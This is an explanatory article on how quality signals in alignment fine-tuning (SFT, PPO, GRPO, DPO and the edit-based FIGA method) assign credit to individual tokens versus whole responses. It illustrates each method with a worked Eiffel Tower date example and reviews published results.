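# Token-level and response-level quality signals in alignment fine-tuning

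## What is a quality signal, and what can it be attached to?

Alignment fine-tuning trains a language model that already writes fluent text to follow instructions, get facts right and avoid harmful answers. This requires a quality signal, which is information about which outputs are good and which are bad. A response-level signal is one judgement on a complete response, either a score or a preference for it over another response. A token-level signal is a separate weight or reward for each token, or small piece of text. The most widely used methods start from response-level judgements, but work on finer signals has grown quickly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way to divide credit for an outcome among the parts of what a model did.

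### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes the prompt, x, together with the tokens it has produced so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a special end token. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form, with π standing for the model:

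π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

A product of hundreds of small numbers is awkward to handle, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of a token is zero if the model gives it a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

As a running example, someone asks when and where the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model gives the poor response "It opened in 1899 in Paris". An editor changes one word to produce the revision "It opened in 1889 in Paris". Real systems may split a year into several tokens, but here each word counts as one, so both responses have six tokens and differ only at the fourth. If the model gave the six tokens of the poor response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 (invented numbers), the whole response would have a probability of about 0.026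 and a log-probability of about −3.65, of which the year contributes −1.61. The words "in Paris" end both responses but follow a different year in each, so the model computes their probabilities separately and the values may differ.

The simplest way to fine-tune is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses. The loss, which training minimizes, is the negative log-probability of the response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but masks out the prompt, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. SFT on the revision raises the probability of all six tokens with the same weight, so "It" counts as much as "1889".

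Putting a weight w_t in front of each token's log-probability gives a template that covers much more than SFT:

loss = −Σ_t w_t log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

A positive weight w_t makes training raise the probability of token t, a negative weight makes training lower it, and a weight of zero means training does not directly change it. SFT sets every w_t to 1. Response-level reinforcement learning computes one number for the response and assigns it to every token. Token-level methods let w_t vary within the response, and they differ mainly in where the weights come from.

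Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive a general version of the template in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. They write the gradient of each method (the direction in which training moves the model's parameters) as a sum with one term per token. Each term is multiplied by a "gradient coefficient" that sets whether the update pushes the token's probability up or down, and how strongly. This coefficient is the template's w_t, and it is treated as a constant at each update even when its formula depends on the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, fits the template only through its gradient, which is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, because its loss is not a weighted sum of log-probabilities.

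### From preferences to rewards

SFT requires a good response to copy, but for many qualities it is hard to describe a perfect answer. People can still compare two answers. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The running example is such a pair, with the revision as the chosen response. It is a minimal pair because one response was edited from the other and the two differ in few places.

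To turn comparisons into scores, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring the chosen response is

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. A reward model is a network that learns these scores. In the usual construction, as Lambert describes it, developers add a small output layer to a language model that produces a single number from the model's internal state at the last token. They then train the model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over a collection of preference pairs. In the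 early pipelines that Wang and colleagues describe, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates a response, the reward model scores it (or an automatic checker does, if the answer can be checked), and training uses the score to make that response more or less likely. The raw score would be a poor weight because if every response scored between 5 and 6, training would push all of them up. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the model's average action in the same situation.

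The two algorithms that matter most here estimate the advantage differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict from each partial response how much reward is still to come. If the prediction drops once "1899" is on the page, that token tends to receive a negative advantage. PPO's weights thus vary from token to token, although the reward model issued only one number for the whole response. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does without the value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group:

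A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response then receives the same advantage, A. In a group of two, with reward 0 for the poor response and 1 for the revision, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. All six tokens of the poor response get −1, including "Paris", which is correct. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes giving every token the same advantage as a key limitation of the method.

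The quality part of GRPO's weight is the same for every token in a response, but the full weight is not quite uniform. Both algorithms limit how far one round of training can move a token's probability, and both often penalise drift from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. These corrections vary from token to token but do not measure quality. The weight also depends on response length. In an example from Lambert, two responses have the same advantage, but one has four tokens and the other seven. Averaging the loss within each response gives each token a gradient of 0.25 in the shorter response and 0.14 in the longer one.

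### Three senses of "granularity"

Writers often call a method fine-grained or token-level without saying which of three things they mean. The first is the unit that a person or reward model evaluates, which may be a response, a sentence, a reasoning step or a single word. The second is how much the two responses in a pair differ, which may be by one word or nearly every word. The third is the unit at which the loss acts, which depends on whether w_t is constant across a response or changes within it. Developers can choose the three more or less independently.

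| Set-up | Unit judged | Where the two responses differ | Unit at which the loss acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on two separately written responses | Response | Almost everywhere | Response |
| DPO on the running example | Response | One token | Response |
| Running example, with weight on the year only | Response | One token | Token |
| A reader marks "1899" as wrong, and training uses the mark | Token | No second response | Token |
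| PPO with an ordinary reward model | Response | No fixed pair | Token |
| GRPO | Response | No fixed pair | Response |

A number at every token is weak evidence that a method has token-level information about quality, as reward models show. Lambert sorts them by what they predict. An ordinary reward model gives one score for a response. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, and training it requires a label for each step. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the probability that the final answer will be right, but its developers train it by copying one label, correct or incorrect, onto every token of the response. Nobody has judged the individual tokens, so those in a faulty step are labelled correct if the final answer is right. Lambert calls the result potentially noisy.

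### One choice or many

The choice of unit reflects two ways of describing what a model does when it writes. In the bandit framing, named after the slot machine, the model sees a prompt, chooses a whole response, and receives one reward for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this makes feedback sparse. The framing still has practical appeal because a text generator doesn't need to learn how the world reacts to each move, as a learner in robotics or games does. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

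The alternative is a Markov decision process, in which the model moves through a sequence of situations (states), and in each one takes an action and may receive a reward. For language models, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state in *From r to Q* as the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token. In the running example, "1899" and "1889" are two of the actions available in the state reached after "It opened in". *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) favors this description, arguing that a bandit policy, which maps a prompt straight to a distribution over sentences, misses the token-by-token way language models generate text. The paper replaces the sentence-level reward with a reward for each token.

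Under the token-by-token framing the Bradley–Terry model keeps its shape, but each response's score becomes a sum of token rewards:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(Σ_t r_t(chosen) − Σ_t r_t(rejected))

A preference label constrains only the difference between the two sums. Suppose the revision leads by 2. The label would be the same whether the whole lead came from the year, or half came from the year and half from the words "in Paris" following a correct date. Many divisions of the reward among tokens fit the same preferences, so a change of framing adds no information about which token was at fault. That information has to come from further data or an assumption.

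Ordinary practice mixes the framings. Rafailov and colleagues observe that the standard pipeline learns its reward as a bandit problem, assigns it at the final token, and then optimises token by token, which they call "an interesting contradiction". This mixture explains why training on human feedback differs from other reinforcement learning, which usually discounts later rewards. Lambert reports that virtually all systems trained on human feedback leave discounting out, because the score belongs to the whole response and nothing justifies giving earlier tokens less of it.

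### Why want a finer signal, and why distrust one

The case for finer signals begins with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response caused its overall result. This gets harder as responses get longer. Zhang gives typical lengths of around 500 tokens for the single-turn responses of early training on human feedback, 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for software agents in one reported set-up. With a single reward for the episode, one wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Uniform weights can still work, because a good token such as "Paris" also appears in responses that score well, and its undeserved penalties tend to average out over many samples. A signal that penalised "1899" directly would need fewer samples. Zhang accepts that the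 uniform approximation works for shorter outputs, and many alignment tasks involve answers of only a few hundred tokens, so the argument from length is weaker for them than for mathematics or agents.

The first doubt is about what token-level credit means. Zhang defines it as the difference in expected reward between letting the model continue from the actual token and letting it continue from a substitute in the same position. The credit therefore depends on the substitute. If the correct year is 1889 and the grader only checks correctness, the token "1899" has negative credit compared with "1889" but zero credit compared with "1901", which is also wrong. Some faults, such as a missing safety warning, don't correspond to any token in the response.

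Estimating the contrast for every token would also require generating many continuations, so most methods use something that takes less compute, such as a value function, a judge model or a ratio between two models' probabilities. Zhang classes these as proxies until someone checks them against actual continuations. They can even have the wrong sign. In Zhang's demonstration, a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the observed reward is always 1. The log doesn't record what the other action would have earned under the same flip. One can fill in those missing rewards to make the first action either better or worse by half a point on average, and the recorded text, actions and rewards are identical in both cases. The result applies where something outside the text affects the outcome, which is common for agents that use tools. For a single answer to a fixed prompt,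 the visible text comes much closer to including everything that affects the outcome.

Yang and colleagues' training results give a reason for caution. They trained a model on token-by-token guidance from a copy of itself that could see a reference solution. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined, while the model increasingly referred to a solution it could not see. To fix this, they separate the sign of w_t from its size. The sign determines whether a token is reinforced or penalised, and a wrong sign damages the model, so they take it from the checked result of the whole response, even though that signal is sparse. The token-by-token guidance affects only the size of each update.

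## How does a preference between whole responses reach individual tokens?

A preference label records only that one response is better than another, but training on it changes the probabilities of the tokens in both. With DPO, it is easy to follow how the label affects individual tokens, because DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. DPO is also common, and Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it or a variant of it.

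### One number for every token

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a shortcut to the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty. As Lambert shows in working through the algebra, the model that best meets this goal gives a response y the probability

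π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π\* gives the DPO loss, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

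loss = −log σ(R(y_c) − R(y_r)), where R(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

In code, the loss needs just four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under each of the two models. The gradient treats every token of a response alike:

∇loss = −β c [Σ_t ∇log π(y_c,t | x, earlier tokens) − Σ_t ∇log π(y_r,t | x, earlier tokens)]

c = σ(R(y_r) − R(y_c))

In the template of weighted log-probabilities, w_t is +βc for every token in the chosen response and −βc for every token in the rejected one. The factor c depends on how well the model already ranks the pair. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both values of R are zero and c is 0.5. If β is 0.1, the weights are then 0.05 and −0.05. Later, c is about 0.12 if R is 2 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and about 0.88 if it is 2 lower. The weight therefore varies between pairs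 and over time, but all tokens in a response share the same weight.

### The running example, word by word

In one example pair, the chosen response is "It opened in 1889 in Paris" and the rejected one is "It opened in 1899 in Paris". The first three words are the same in both and follow the same text, so their log-probabilities are equal and their gradients cancel exactly. The pair therefore doesn't directly train the model to change the probabilities of these words, but they may still shift a little because the model computes all its predictions with shared parameters.

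The two responses are identical until the fourth word, where they differ. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. At the fourth word, the two gradients combine to raise the logit of "1889" and lower that of "1899" by the same amount, and they leave every other logit unchanged. Suppose the model gave "1889" a probability of 0.1 and "1899" a probability of 0.2, and an unrealistically large update moves each logit by 0.5. The probabilities become about 0.17 and 0.12. The pair contains no information about the equally wrong "1901", so its logit stays the same, and its probability rises by about 1% in relative terms.

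Training raises the probability of "in Paris" after "1889", the correct year, and lowers it after "1899". The model processes the two contexts in much the same way, so these pushes largely cancel, but the downward push can be larger. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 after "1889" and 0.9 after "1899". The push on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so the downward push is twice the upward one (0.1 against 0.05). If both contexts relied on exactly the same parameters, "Paris" would become less likely after both years. When the two responses share a long ending, this can contribute to likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls during preference training.

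Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this pattern for pairs that differ in one token in the middle. To a first approximation, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the chosen response's earlier tokens unchanged, raises the probability of the differing token and lowers the probabilities of the later ones. The proof treats next-token probabilities as directly adjustable and assumes that the model is at least as confident of the shared ending after the chosen token as after the rejected one. They also compared gradients token by token in GPT-2 small for the sentence "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for identical words were much more alike, and nearly parallel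 for some.

The signal is concentrated at the year because of how the pair was built, since DPO would apply the same weights to any two responses. If the rejected response were "The tower in Paris opened in 1899", almost nothing would cancel, and training would push down "Paris" with the same weight as the wrong year.

### Deriving the same loss from token rewards

The original derivation treats a response as a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss by treating each token as a choice, where s_t is the text so far, a_t is the next token and r(s_t, a_t) is that token's reward. They again maximize total reward minus a penalty for drift.

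They begin with two quantities. Q\*(s, a) is everything the model can still expect to gain, penalties included, if it adds token a to text s and then continues in the best possible way. V\*(s) is the value of the text before that choice. For the best policy, π\*, they are related by

β log π\*(a_t | s_t) = Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)

This Q\* is a "soft" Q-function. The drift penalty makes the best policy spread probability over tokens in proportion to exp(Q\*/β). Without the penalty, the best policy would always pick the token with the highest value. V\* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model already has this form, with its logits acting as Q\*, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*.

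The next ingredient, the Bellman equation, splits Q\* into what the model gets now and what it can get later:

Q\*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) + V\*(s_(t+1))

The middle term is the reference model's part of the drift penalty. After the final token, V\* is zero. Substituting this expression into the first equation gives

β log [π\*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] = r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_(t+1)) − V\*(s_t)

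The left side is the implicit token reward, which equals the token's actual reward plus the change the token makes to the value of the text.

Now add up the actual rewards over a whole response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting value survives:

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t β log [π\*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] + V\*(s_0)

Both responses start from the same prompt, so they have the same V\*(s_0). This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, just as Z(x) did, leaving the DPO loss.

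An implicit token reward measures how much better or worse a token is than the value expected before choosing it. Suppose β is 1 and, after "It opened in", the reference model gives "1889" and "1899" a probability of 0.5 each. The right year earns a reward of 1, the wrong year −1, and all other tokens 0. The value of the text before the year is then 0.43, and the best policy gives the right year a probability of 0.88 and the wrong year 0.12. Their implicit rewards are log(0.88/0.5), or 0.57, and log(0.12/0.5), or −1.43. These still differ by 2, but each is 0.43 lower than the actual reward because the value of the preceding text is subtracted. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call the implicit reward an advantage.

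Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent the best policy for any token-level reward, so the form of the loss allows correct credit for each token. But training may not find that policy. Deriving the loss from tokens changes neither the loss nor its gradient, which still applies the same scalar to every token. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

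### Why the token rewards are not unique

Even perfect training would not reveal which tokens a judge had rewarded. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each partial text, and change the rewards to

r′(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)

This is potential-based shaping, which moves reward from one token to another without changing the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999). In the example, the potential Φ can be 1 for any unfinished text that contains "1899" and 0 for everything else, including finished responses.

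| | It | opened | in | 1899 | in | Paris | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward r | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Φ after the token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Shaped reward r′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The shaped reward does not penalise the wrong year but does penalise "Paris", which is correct. A policy that maximises the total still avoids "1899" to the same extent, because Φ must return to zero by the end, so every continuation of "1899" incurs a penalty of 1. Because the totals are equal, comparisons between complete responses cannot distinguish r from r′, however many are made.

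The log-ratio between two given models is still a definite number for each token. The best policy gives "1899" an implicit reward of −1.43 under either version, because under r′ the value of the text after the year already reflects the loss to come. DPO thus picks one of many possible divisions of the reward, crediting each token when it changes the model's prospects. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) adopt this division as a convention in *Se-DPO*, which weights tokens by the size of their implicit rewards, on the grounds that anyone with the two models can reproduce it. The choice matters for methods that turn token rewards directly into weights. Without looking ahead, such a method using r′ would teach the model to avoid "Paris" and do nothing about the year.

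### Does the credit land on the right words?

Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit assignment in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had trained with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The altered words stood out, including the second error, even though it came after the first. The other tokens kept similar values. Two further posts, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the errors, gave similar results.

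Three pairs edited by the researchers show that such credit can occur, but not how often. The paper does not count the errors found and missed, or compare the results with a simpler signal, such as how improbable each word is given the post. The salary error was also easy to catch, since the post mentions 38k. Rafailov and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a large-scale study.

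The paper's other experiment, which used beam search, bears on the question less directly. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, which in the paper's theory amounts to searching for a high total reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against the test set's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. A model trained with PPO showed a similar but smaller rise and then a decline, so the pattern is not specific to DPO's token rewards.

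Other studies have found less precise credit assignment. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a single coloured pair of responses, to compare plain DPO with DPO-BMC, a variant that weights tokens unequally. DPO-BMC gave higher rewards to a decisive phrase, "descending order", and penalised the incorrect tokens in the rejected response, where plain DPO was imprecise. Zhao and colleagues tracked implicit rewards through a whole training run and found that the tokens with the largest rewards early and late in training overlapped by only 56%. The rewards also fluctuated more where the reference model was unsure of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. A large implicit reward can therefore reflect either a learned preference or a position where many words would fit.

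A reward model that ranks whole responses more accurately doesn't always train a better policy. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) compares a reward model derived from DPO with Q-RM, which is designed to score individual tokens. The DPO-derived model ranked the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, more accurately, but training against Q-RM produced better policies. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper also found that DPO's implicit rewards can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. They attribute this to training being at an early stage and think the rewards become more reliable later.

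### What many varied pairs can and cannot teach

Response-level training provides information about a token only through the comparisons in which it appears. Suppose "It opened in 1889 in Paris" is preferred to "It opened in 1899 in Lyon". The year and the city both differ, so this pair alone doesn't show which one decided the preference. If "Paris" appears in rejected responses about as often as in chosen ones across other pairs, while the response with the right year is always chosen, the updates to "Paris" largely cancel and the updates to the year accumulate. The factor c also helps, because a model that has wrongly attributed the preference to the city will misrank the pairs where "Paris" appears with the wrong year, and c gives those pairs the largest weights. Varied data can therefore determine whether the year or the city matters, which affects how the model ranks other answers. It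 can't resolve the shaping ambiguity, but that ambiguity doesn't change the optimal policy.

Adding more preference pairs doesn't by itself help with a feature that always accompanies the label. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The idea is that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. But any stylistic habit that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one will coincide with the label in pair after pair, and the loss can't separate it from quality.

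What a model learns about particular tokens also transfers poorly to other wordings. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived how training on one pair changes the implicit reward of a different response. The change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from a training response and one from the other response. Training on a chosen response raises the other response's reward where the tokens match and their contexts are similar. It can lower that reward where the tokens differ but could replace each other, even if the two responses mean the same thing.

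To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four fixed answers expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. They compared DPO-style implicit rewards with ordinary (explicit) reward models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed their ranking of the reworded answers. Eight fixed answers provide extremely little variety, but the weakness persisted in models trained on UltraFeedback, a broad preference dataset, where explicit reward models usually did better on paraphrased and translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

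The content of the responses matters as well as their variety. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten models to turn questions into database queries, using DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect queries. When the responses contained only queries, DPO lowered accuracy for six of the ten models. When they also included step-by-step reasoning, the same loss improved all ten, and the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. The reasoning also changed the supervised fine-tuning that came before DPO, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how DPO assigns credit to tokens.

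## How can a bad response and its revision be turned into token weights in a loss?

DPO gives every token in a response the same weight, even when the pair comes from an edit that shows where the fault was. A loss can instead use the edit directly by giving positive weight to the tokens the editor added, negative weight to the tokens the editor removed, and little or no weight to the rest. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) introduced this method as FIGA and describes it as the first attempt to use fine-grained quality signals for alignment without reinforcement learning.

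The idea of learning from edits came from *Second Thoughts are Best* (2023), which also starts with pairs of texts, one in conflict with human values and one in line with them. An algorithm finds a chain of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the first text into the second, and the model learns to write out that chain. Reinforcement learning then refines the result. People can inspect the editing steps, but the model imitates them like any other text, and the loss doesn't treat good and bad tokens differently. FIGA also compares the two texts, but uses the comparison to set the weights w_t.

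### Building the pairs

Guo and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. They gave it prompts from five public datasets, some of human preferences and others of ordinary instructions, each prompt paired with a reference answer. A reward model scored both answers. The researchers kept a prompt only if Alpaca's answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3, and the two scores differed by more than 3.5.

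ChatGPT then revised each poor answer. It first received the question and both answers, and picked the main fault in Alpaca's answer from four options: inaccurate content, missing detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful or irrelevant content. It then followed a second prompt, written for that fault, to fix the answer with few edits, using material from the reference. Because the reference supplied the right answer, ChatGPT didn't need to know it. The resulting dataset, SPA (SubPar Alignment), has 17,333 triples of prompt, initial answer and revision. Guo and colleagues put the cost of using ChatGPT at $21.45.

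They could have trained on the references directly. But a reference may be written in a style far from Alpaca's own, and they wanted targets close to what the model already produces. The averages show how far the revisions moved:

| | Initial answer | Revision | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −1.07 | 1.78 | 3.94 |
| Mean edits from the initial answer | 0 | 39 | 76 |

The revisions close 57% of the reward gap between the initial answers and the references with 52% as many edits, so ChatGPT's average edit raised the score only slightly more than the average edit needed to turn an initial answer into its reference. The revisions are better described as halfway to the references than as small, precise corrections. ChatGPT's output averaged 143 tokens per entry, so if the edit counts refer to tokens, each revision changes roughly one token in four. The running example is simpler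 than most of this data, but the proportion it changes, one token in six, is not very different.

### From edits to weights

To find the changed tokens, FIGA uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. A program computes it by filling in a grid. The cell D(i, j) holds the fewest edits that turn the first i tokens of the initial answer into the first j tokens of the revision:

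D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + m }

The three options are deleting a token, inserting one, and pairing the two current tokens, where m is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. In the running example, the first three words match, so D(3, 3) is 0. At the year, deletion and insertion would each give a total of 2, while substituting "1889" for "1899" gives 1, so the program uses the substitution. The last two words match, so the final distance is 1. Tracing the path with the lowest total back through the grid shows which tokens the revision added, removed, replaced or kept.

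FIGA then assigns weights with three constants. In the revision, an added or substituted token gets α and every other token gets γ. In the initial answer, a deleted or substituted token gets a penalty of β and every other token gets zero. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The loss is

loss = −Σ_t a_t log π(ỹ_t | x, earlier tokens) + Σ_t b_t log π(ŷ_t | x, earlier tokens)

where ỹ is the revision with weights a_t, and ŷ is the initial answer with weights b_t. In the general template, w_t is a_t for the revision and −b_t for the initial answer. Guo and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.5 and γ to 0, which means that training ignores every token the revision kept.

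SFT is the special case where α and γ are 1 and β is 0. Guo and colleagues also compare the weights to a simplified version of PPO's advantages, since both determine which tokens training makes more or less likely. But PPO updates its advantages as it samples new responses, whereas FIGA trains on responses that Alpaca generated before training began.

### The running example with FIGA

Suppose that after "It opened in" the model gives "1889" a probability of 0.2, "1899" a probability of 0.6, and "1901" the remaining 0.2.

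| Weight w_t | It | opened | in | 1889 / 1899 | in | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two years contribute to the loss. The first term is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the second is 0.5 × log 0.6, or −0.26, for a total of 1.35.

Both years compete for the same position, so their gradients combine. The push on the logit of any token k with probability p_k is

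push_k = α [k is "1889"] − β [k is "1899"] − (α − β) p_k

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This gives +0.9 for "1889", −0.8 for "1899" and −0.1 for "1901". An unrealistically large step of half that size would change the three probabilities from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to about 0.35, 0.44 and 0.21. Unlike DPO, FIGA pushes the third logit down, because α is larger than β, but the other wrong year still becomes slightly more likely.

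FIGA differs most clearly from DPO in how it treats the words after the year, "in Paris". DPO can make them less likely, while FIGA gives them a weight of zero in both answers, so their probabilities change only through updates to shared parameters.

### A penalty without a floor

Of the tokens that the revision deleted or replaced, FIGA penalises only those with a negative log-likelihood below 0.6, which means a probability above e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. In the example, "1899" has a negative log-likelihood of 0.51, so FIGA penalises it. At a probability of 0.5, FIGA would not penalise it, even though the date would be just as wrong. Guo and colleagues say the rule targets tokens that the model is fairly confident about despite their poor quality. They add that training on negative examples is unstable in practice.

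The instability comes from the logarithm. The loss term that rewards "1889" can't fall below zero, which it reaches when the token's probability is 1, but the term that penalizes "1899" has no lower limit. Every tenfold cut in the probability of "1899" lowers the loss by another 0.5 × 2.30, or 1.15, whether the cut is from 0.1 to 0.01 or from one in a million to one in ten million. Raising the probability of "1889" from 0.9 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.11. Once the model has learned the right date, most of the remaining reduction in loss comes from making "1899" even less likely, though it is already unlikely.

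Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RIFT* that, for whole responses with negative rewards, the loss has no lower bound and its slope with respect to the response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For a single token, the push on the logit is milder. It equals β(1 − p), which stays bounded but grows as the token becomes less likely. With β = 0.5, it rises from 0.2 when p is 0.6 to almost 0.5 when p is near zero. DPO is better protected because its factor c shrinks as the model learns to rank a pair correctly. *RIFT* instead replaces log p with p for negative examples. Applied to one token, this changes the push to βp(1 − p), which disappears as p approaches zero.

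FIGA's threshold could serve the same purpose, depending on when the program checks it. If the program recalculates each token's probability during training, the penalty on "1899" turns off once the probability falls below 0.55, which in the example happens after one large step. If it checks only once, before training, the penalty stays on and still has no floor. Guo and colleagues don't say which they did. Their pseudocode assigns the weights inside the training loop. Users of the code release, RUCAIBox's *FIGA* (2024), must also replace the file that defines the LLaMA model, where a program could read the current probabilities. Both details are consistent with recalculating the probabilities during training, but neither proves it.

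The penalty clearly needs some limit. When Guo and colleagues penalised every changed token in the initial answers, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The average reward fell to 3.01, below the starting Alpaca model's 3.96. Penalising only the unlikely bad tokens (those at 0.6 or above) was nearly as harmful, reducing MMLU accuracy to 30.2%. This agrees with the mathematics, because those tokens receive the strongest push and have little probability left to lose.

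### How well FIGA performed

Guo and colleagues compared FIGA with five other training methods, all starting from Alpaca-7B. Besides SFT, DPO and PPO, they included CoH, which labels answers as helpful or unhelpful in the text itself, and RRHF, which adds a ranking loss to SFT. They trained one version of PPO on the SPA prompts and another on 84,908 examples, nearly five times as many.

The paper's overall score averages seven measures: the reward model's mean score on 3,608 held-out prompts (multiplied by ten), MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model prefers a true answer to popular misconceptions), two tests of social bias, and ChatGPT's 1-to-10 ratings of answers to two sets of open-ended prompts. The table shows this average, recalculated from the published scores, with and without TruthfulQA. The last column shows how human judges compared FIGA's answers with those of each other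 method.

| Method | Average | TruthfulQA | Average of the other six | FIGA's win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | 31.7 | 33.7 | 31.4 | 73% |
| SFT | 31.1 | 22.0 | 32.6 | 57% |
| PPO, SPA prompts | 31.5 | 30.1 | 31.7 | 73% |
| PPO, more data | 33.1 | 36.7 | 32.6 | 83% |
| CoH | 31.3 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 57% |
| RRHF | 32.7 | 32.9 | 32.7 | 73% |
| DPO | 32.7 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 73% |
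| FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 33.7 | |

The published averages for CoH (32.7) and RRHF (31.3) were probably swapped, since their individual scores average 31.3 for CoH and 32.7 for RRHF. The other averages are correct, and FIGA ranks first either way.

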